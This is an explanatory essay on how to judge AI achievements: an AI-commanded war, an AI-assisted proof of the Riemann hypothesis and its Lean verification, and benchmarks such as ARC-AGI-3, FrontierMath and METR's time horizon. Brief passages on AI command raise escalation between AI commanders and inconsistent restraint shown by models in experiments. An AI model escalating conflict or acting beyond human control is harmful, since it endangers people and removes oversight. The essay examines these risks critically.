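If a future war went better and a government announced that an AI had commanded its forces, it would be hard to know how much credit the AI deserved. It would be even harder than judging how much credit a chief executive deserves for a company's results, because nobody would have fought the same war under a good human general for comparison.

A run of victories may look like stronger evidence of a commander's skill than it is. If two sides were equal and luck decided each battle, a given side would win five in a row about 3 per cent of the time ((1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32). But real battles are neither evenly matched nor independent. An army strong enough to win each battle with a probability of 80 per cent would win five in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33), even under a mediocre commander. An army that wins the first battle also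 often faces a weaker enemy in the next. If its chances in successive battles were 50, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent, it would win all five about 24 per cent of the time, even though the two sides started equal.

Even in the idealised case, five wins don't reliably distinguish a good commander from an average one. A commander skilful enough to win 60 per cent of equal battles would win five in a row about 8 per cent of the time, only about two and a half times as often as an average commander. Someone who initially saw a one-in-ten chance that a particular commander was that skilful should raise it to about one in five after the five wins.

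The AlphaDogfight result was also five wins out of five, but it is much better evidence because both sides flew simulated F-16s, each round started afresh, and the organisers could have run a hundred more. Similarly, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played on the same board under the same rules. In a war, the side with the more advanced AI is also likely to have more money, better intelligence and better weapons, any of which could explain the victory.

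The people around the machine make its contribution even harder to judge. Presidents set its aims, officers approve or reject its proposals, and soldiers carry them out with more or less skill. To separate its contribution from theirs, historians would need the full record of what it recommended and what people changed. Armed forces keep such records secret for decades, and the winning side would have a strong incentive to release only the flattering parts. After a defeat, people might instead blame the machine. The headline on O'Connor's article says that AI "betrayed" the war, although the article says that the machine is not solely to blame.

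A long series of wargames would be more informative than a war. Organisers could set AI against the best human staffs in hundreds of campaigns, make the two swap sides so that neither always had the stronger army, and ask outsiders to write the rules. People could still doubt the games' realism, because nobody knows how to simulate the morale of an army or the patience of voters, and those can decide a war.

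### Rules on the use of force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban them or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt.

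The directive covers weapons, so it has little bearing on software that only gives advice. If a program planned an entire campaign and a general signed the plan unread, the weapons could still comply with the directive. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and those talks also focus on systems that select and attack targets. The talks operate by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York, with Russia among those against.

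Nuclear weapons are a partial exception to the focus on individual weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement was a political statement, and neither side can inspect the other's command system to check whether humans have that control.

China has its own reason for keeping machines out of command. Only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". The official military newspaper regularly says that final authority belongs to the human commander, and a 2025 article in it argued that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war, according to War on the Rocks. So no major power has given AI the authority it would need to win a victory openly credited to it.

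### For and against delegating command

The usual argument for delegating military decisions to machines is speed. If one side's machines can find a weakness and attack within minutes, an opponent whose officers need hours to respond may lose before the officers decide what to do. This argument is strong for missile defence, where people may have only seconds to act, but much weaker for a campaign, where many important decisions take days and a hasty one can start a wider war. As the Iran war shows, faster strikes don't necessarily bring a government closer to its aims.

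Another argument is that people are bad at this work too. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship had no AI to speak of, and later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors. A machine doesn't panic or get tired, so it might avoid some of these mistakes. But Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing practice could make the same errors faster. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

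Loyalty is another argument for AI command. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into two of the country's most senior generals, and a ruler who distrusts his officers might well prefer a commander that can't plot against him. That should alarm everyone else, because officers who refuse unlawful orders are among the last protections against a government that turns its army on its own people.

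Opponents of delegation often say that a machine can't be held responsible. A state could instead hold responsible the person who delegated the decision, but in practice it would be hard to punish a general for following advice that had been right a thousand times before. Human approval can also become a formality. David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London warned in The Guardian that people may feel detached from the consequences of a strike when a machine has done the thinking.

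Concerns about escalation are harder to answer. Two AI commanders could respond to each other faster than any government could intervene, and Payne's experiment suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in the next. He also cites work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. If that is right, governments have an incentive to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which is the one most people would least like to hand over to a machine.

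Much of the disagreement is about whether human review still catches enough errors to justify the delay. Armed forces could measure this by planting known mistakes in exercises and counting how many reviewers find when working at different speeds. The results would be more useful than a general assurance that a human remains "in the loop", though an army might want to keep them secret from its enemies.

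### Public opposition

In a Quinnipiac poll taken in March 2026, during the first weeks of the Iran war, 69 per cent of Americans opposed the military use of AI, although nearly half of older respondents favoured it, according to HotHardware. "Military use" can mean anything from ordering spare parts to choosing targets, so the figure doesn't show how many people would object to any particular use.

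People may also oppose AI generals without doubting their ability. Some may expect them to blunder, but others may expect them to be very good at killing. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking first whether an AI would command better than the best human general, and then whether it should be allowed to. People who answered yes to the first question and no to the second would not need to see a machine win a war, because they would already accept that machines had surpassed humans at fighting one.

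## The proof of a famous mathematical problem

In November 2026 an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Specialists confirmed the proof by computer within a day, which nobody could do for a novel or a military victory. Judging how much credit the machine deserves is much harder, and very few people can follow what it produced.

### What the hypothesis says

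Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are whole numbers above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many lie below any given number. For the first trillion numbers, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and misses by about 38,000, an error of about one in a million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). But nobody could guarantee that the formula would be as accurate for numbers too large to check.

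In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the size of the error to what mathematicians now call the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, it is the sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and can be plotted as points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the positions of those other zeros determine how much the count of primes differs from the estimate. The Riemann hypothesis is that those zeros all lie on the vertical line where the first part of the number is one half.

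If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) for every *x* above about 2,700. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is much smaller.

In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that trillions of zeros lie on the line. Such checking cannot prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a single one off the line would refute it. Many published theorems begin by assuming that the hypothesis or a broader version of it is true, so a proof confirms all of them at once. A proof has no immediate practical use, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

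### A milestone named in advance

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. That year the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis.

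In December 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, told his readers to imagine how they would feel when an AI proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way now. After the proof, he called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

It matters that people had named this problem beforehand, because mathematics has thousands of open problems, and an AI might solve a few that happen to suit it while failing at the rest. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* argues that this was a reasonable objection to earlier successes but doesn't apply here.

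Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, guessed in October that it might come in 2050. In 2023, AI researchers' median date for a machine solving a long-standing problem without help was also 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. Claude itself put the chance of a proof in the following 40 days at 0.05 per cent. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who had objected to the wording of the Marcus–Brundage wager, lost an even-odds bet with a deadline of the end of 2026.

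These forecasts make it hard to claim afterwards that the problem was easy all along. But they were about when a proof would come, and few of the forecasters had written down what a proof would show about machines.

### Six months of AI mathematics

Exactly six months before the announcement, OpenAI reported that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be one unit apart. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July.

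In August Anthropic reported that it had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The remaining third could have required entirely different ideas, so this doesn't mean Claude was two thirds of the way to a full proof.

Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, later reached the same bound by combining older methods, and asked whether people could have done so 26 years before Claude. If they could have, Claude found something that experts had overlooked but were capable of finding. That is still useful, but it's weaker evidence of superiority than an idea no person could have had.

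OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In October it released 706 results at once, by Understanding AI's count, and mathematicians came to call that release "The Drop".

### The announcement

On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his personal website claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version covering a family of related functions, known as Dirichlet L-functions. By his account, he and an internal version of Claude began the work on 6 October and found the decisive step late on Sunday 15 November.

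Alpöge released 14 archive files of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months.

A mathematician using Lean writes out every definition and step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones, starting from a few basic axioms. It rejects gaps that a human reader might let pass, however plausible the argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this makes the kernel very different from Claude, though both are software. Claude can guess wrong, while the kernel only applies fixed rules.

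James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

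### What the checks covered

Even after Lean accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Suppose a programmer defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it had no zeros apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The claim that all its other zeros lie on the line would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

Code can also assume what it should prove. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how an author can add an extra axiom, or mark a step as unfinished and still have everything built on it accepted. Reviewers therefore had to look for several faults. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did many of the checks and published his records.

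| Possible fault | What reviewers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The coded statement isn't the real hypothesis | Compared it, using two tools, with a definition that experts had vetted for Mathlib | Exact match |
| The code contains errors | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
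| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several checkers written in other programming languages examined the proof | All accepted it |
| Lean's logic itself is flawed | Used two checkers that come with a proof, based on set theory, of their own reliability | Both accepted it |

One of these checkers, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five of the files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

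The proof could still be wrong if every checker had a bug that let the same error through, or if experts had misread Mathlib's definition, but both seem very unlikely. Human refereeing is less reliable. When Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees were only 99 per cent certain it was correct after years of checking. Hales and his colleagues later wrote a formal proof to remove the doubt.

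Some number theorists already take the result into account. In *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, Pintz (2026) proves a theorem that depends on a weaker conjecture and notes that the announced proof would establish it. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, critics had raised points of terminology and technique by 1 December but had documented no serious error.

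### A proof that few can read

Alpöge wrote that he had tried turning the proof into ordinary prose and "hit 250,000+ pages". Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the claim had been a joke and apologised. News outlets were still repeating the figure in December.

The code was also much longer than necessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released one version of about 300,000 lines for readability and another of about 76,000. The shorter one has 99.6 per cent fewer lines than the original and proves the same main results. The original length therefore reflects how Claude and Alpöge searched more than how deep the argument is. Even the shorter version would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page.

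Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the argument in 15 steps, with help from three AI systems. His draft is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note that sets out the central logic. If other mathematicians can follow the proof from her note and Rubinstein's account, it will have been unreadable for weeks rather than years.

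Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. Tao said of the proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it, according to a news report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

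Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had worked for almost 12 years on a different proof without using AI. His 940-page draft appeared online hours after Alpöge's note, and Conrad said he saw no major gaps in it. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that within about eight hours readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft, and that page 522 contains a reminder for Masullo to state and prove the main theorems. Nobody has yet shown whether his strategy works.

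If it does, a person working alone might have reached the result about a year later. We could then claim only that the machine was faster, not that it did what humans couldn't. Six weeks is far less than nearly 13 years, but Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student.

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 10 has at most 10 zeros, with a zero repeated five times counted as five. If someone can construct such a polynomial with a zero repeated five times at each point of interest, there can be at most two of those points. Stepanov used this idea to bound the number of points he was counting.

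Repeated zeros depend on calculus, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the same way. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has roughly the same effect as one repetition. Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting. Claude then made a suggestion that Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". It proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, which would mean a million lifts when *X* is a trillion.

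Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His account is the main evidence of who did what, but it has weaknesses. Claude compiled the timeline of the work, and Alpöge warned that his description of Claude's parts paraphrased a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He works for the company that sells Claude, so he might be tempted to exaggerate its role, but as a mathematician he also has a strong reason to claim the best ideas for himself.

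OpenAI may also deserve some of the credit. The timeline begins with a method related to Stepanov's that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and Alpöge acknowledged that OpenAI's work had helped him.

Claude fell far short when it was asked to tackle the hypothesis in August, but succeeded three months later with an expert choosing the direction. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the expert's direction helped, because Anthropic may have improved the model in between and new results had appeared. Steven Strogatz of Cornell called the partnership "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", which seems fair on the available evidence. The proof doesn't meet the milestone in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was for a machine working without human help.

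Anthropic could make the division clearer by publishing the complete sessions with dates. Number theorists could then list the ideas that the shortened proof needs and trace who first suggested each one. Researchers could test this more directly by taking several open problems of similar difficulty and randomly assigning each to Claude alone or to Claude with an expert. Repeating the Riemann work wouldn't help, because a new model could learn the answer from the published proof.

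This candidate allows the strongest comparison with people, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. But many experts spent little time on it because they saw no promising way to start. Part of Claude's advantage may be that it can try unpromising routes without risking a career.

### Navier–Stokes and the Erdős problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Institute's prize question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $10 million or more, according to Port in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. Mathematicians coordinated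 the run but didn't use their expertise to shape the argument.

If that description is right, the machine deserves a larger share of the credit than in the Riemann case. But people soon disputed it. The same day, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge posted their own papers, which showed that a smooth force can make certain fluid equations break down. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

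Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, citing the BBC, reports that critics also said OpenAI had relied on other researchers' work more than it admitted. In early December mathematicians still had less confidence in OpenAI's solution than in the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann note. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times described it.

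In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted the post.

The mathematics in those papers was sound, so a proof checker such as Lean would have accepted it. But a checker doesn't show whether a proof is new or whose ideas it uses. The same mistake is unlikely with the Riemann hypothesis, because number theorists would have known about an earlier proof. The dispute over Navier–Stokes is about how much came from earlier work, which Lean can't settle.

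### The prize and the flotation

The Clay Institute pays the prize only when at least two years have passed since a qualifying outlet published the solution and mathematicians generally accept it. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Alpöge had not yet published a conventional paper, so the prize can't come before late 2028.

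On 2 December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided what to do and that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules allow several people to share the money and don't mention AI. Credit has been disputed before. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the million dollars partly because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

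The timing of the announcement also drew suspicion. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq the day before, and on Friday morning they were sliding towards the offer price of $83. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said that there had been "a constraint to respect" and that the cynical explanation was false. Anyone can download the code and run the checkers, so his motive has no bearing on whether the proof is correct. It matters more for his account of Claude's contribution, which outsiders cannot verify.

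### What the public heard

The BBC, The New York Times, The Guardian and the Associated Press covered the proof, and reports appeared in languages from Estonian to Japanese. It received far more attention than GPT-4.5 did for passing the Turing test, partly because the problem was already famous and carried a million-dollar prize. Readers who had never heard of the zeta function could still understand that people had failed to solve the problem since 1859 and that a machine had helped to solve it.

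Such a reader has to trust mathematicians about everything else, including why the problem was hard, whereas spectators at the AlphaGo match saw Lee Sedol lose. A Tom's Hardware reader asked how the result would help people now, and suggested having Claude clean up the oceans instead. Pure mathematics isn't done for its immediate usefulness, but the question shows why a proof can impress people without convincing them that machines have surpassed humans at anything they care about.

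Commentators disagreed even about whether the machine had done mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, writing in The Observer, compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her objection is strong if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but weaker if it is to find out what is true. Mathematicians had also offered a prize for a proof without requiring that a person find it.

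According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, Bridson told the BBC that people should no longer underrate AI's raw intellectual ability compared with their own, and called mathematics the canary in the coal mine for science and society. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including designing better AI. Understanding AI considers that possible but suggests the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

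The proof isn't enough to choose between them, because programs can check answers in mathematics. Success at a task without such a checker, like running the shop in San Francisco at a profit, would be better evidence that the ability is general.

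## How benchmarks measure the same progress

The Riemann proof was a single event. Researchers track AI from month to month with benchmarks, giving each new system the same set of tasks and scoring it by the same rule. Scores rose very fast in 2026. On one puzzle test, the best comparable score went from about 0.5 per cent in March to 81 per cent by December.

### From tasks to a score

To build a benchmark, researchers collect tasks, write a scoring rule, decide what help a system may have and average the scores. Each choice affects the result. A nearly right answer scores zero under a pass-or-fail rule. If the rule counts steps, a system that succeeds in more steps gets a lower score. Allowing a web browser or a second attempt can also raise a score without any change in the model.

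The number of tasks limits how precise a score can be. If a system has an even chance of answering each of *n* unrelated questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 50/√*n* percentage points. For 43 questions that is about 7.6 points, so a lead of five or six points could easily be luck. Humanity's Last Exam, which Live Science describes as about 2,500 doctoral-level questions, would have a standard error of about one point.

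A benchmark's questions and answers may also appear in a system's training data. A high score may then show only that the system has memorised them, so organisers keep some questions secret.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 small games played on a 64 by 64 grid. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests a program on the games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used by the organisers to test models, and 55 are private and reserved for a competition.

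The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level it completes, the organisers divide the human number of actions by the system's number and square the result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of an AI that scores 1 per cent on a level because it takes 100 actions where a person takes 10. A system with a total below 1 per cent may therefore have completed more than 1 per cent of the levels, but with far more actions than a person needs.

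About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline. They received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and the organisers didn't select them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for a level as the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The Decoder had described the baseline in March as the second-best result among ten first-time players. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, calls it the "upper-median best" count.

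The definition of the human baseline matters a great deal because the ratio of human actions to system actions is squared. Suppose the median player finishes a level in 40 actions and the second-best in 25. A system that takes 40 actions scores 100 per cent against the median player and 39 per cent against the second-best. Players who gave up on a level don't count towards the median. The often repeated statement that humans solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people have solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

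The first reports gave the best score at launch as 0.37 per cent, but *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives it as 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results that the foundation published on 4 December. ARC Prize now reports scores with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test).

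| Model | When reported | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

### Why one model has two scores

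With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses older parts of a long session.

OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed context, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

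Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, far above its best result on the standard harness. Its scores on the standard harness were also erratic, falling from 35.2 per cent at "none" to 17.5 per cent at "low". If more reasoning can halve a score, the test is measuring something besides reasoning, and a likely candidate is how well a model takes notes.

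François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This rule is sensible because a custom harness can contain much of the answer. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one.

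The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because every model works under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW itself, had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

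With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What a high puzzle score proves

Companies can train their models for a type of puzzle without seeing a benchmark's secret games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar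 puzzles, but the pattern can't show what data Anthropic used.

Small or specialised systems also help to check whether a benchmark measures general intelligence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. Large language models have many thousands of times as many parameters. If such a narrow program can solve a third of the puzzles, solving a third is weak evidence of general intelligence, just as winning at chess was after Deep Blue. But nobody has shown that a program so small can master ARC-AGI-3.

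ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It calls GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users complained of faults in Astra the same week it achieved the score. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

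### FrontierMath

Benchmarks of expert knowledge have also become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Specialists wrote its hardest set, Tier 4, to resemble short research projects. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98 per cent, which would be 42 problems out of 43. The model then solved the last one, and about 14 months after the set's release Epoch declared it saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

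The number of problems fell because Epoch revised FrontierMath in June, after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems across all tiers. The 2025 and 2026 scores therefore come from slightly different tests, but bad problems can't explain the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent, and the best model scored 5 per cent.

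It is hard to tell from the score how Astra compares with people. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, so a brilliant number theorist might do badly on most of them. Astra almost certainly beats any individual on breadth, but to show that it beats the best specialists, someone would have to compare it with a different expert on each problem. A correct final answer also shows less than a proof, because a system can sometimes guess the answer from a pattern without being able to prove it.

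Mathematicians had a better test by then. The open problems that AI solved in the autumn had no answer key, so no model could have memorised the solutions.

### METR's time horizon

Lay readers can't tell from a percentage how much work a machine can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time instead. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it, and the system itself may take much less time or much more.

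METR gives people tasks, mostly in software, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed as each task's length. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length *t*, the curve has the form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

METR chooses the values of *h* and *k* that best match the AI's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The value of *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases.

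A system with a horizon of four hours and, for simplicity, a *k* of 1 would succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than about two and a half minutes. The curve is least reliable at such extremes, but a manager would still be badly wrong to assume that the system could safely be left alone for four hours.

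In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the table METR published in January 2026, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

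The main difficulty is that METR has too few long tasks. In the January version, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It estimated the rest, and if those estimates are double the true times, the longest horizons will be roughly doubled too. A very capable system also fails too few tasks for METR to fit a curve well. If it completes 29 of the 31 long tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time must be beyond the longest tasks, but how far beyond depends on two failures, and a fault in either task could change the answer by days.

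METR also says that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. Programming tasks are easy to mark and come with clear instructions, so a system with a 16-hour horizon in software couldn't necessarily manage two days of work on a hospital ward.

### Defining AGI by scores

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a single score for AGI, which they defined as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. It gives ten components, each worth 10 per cent:

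- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
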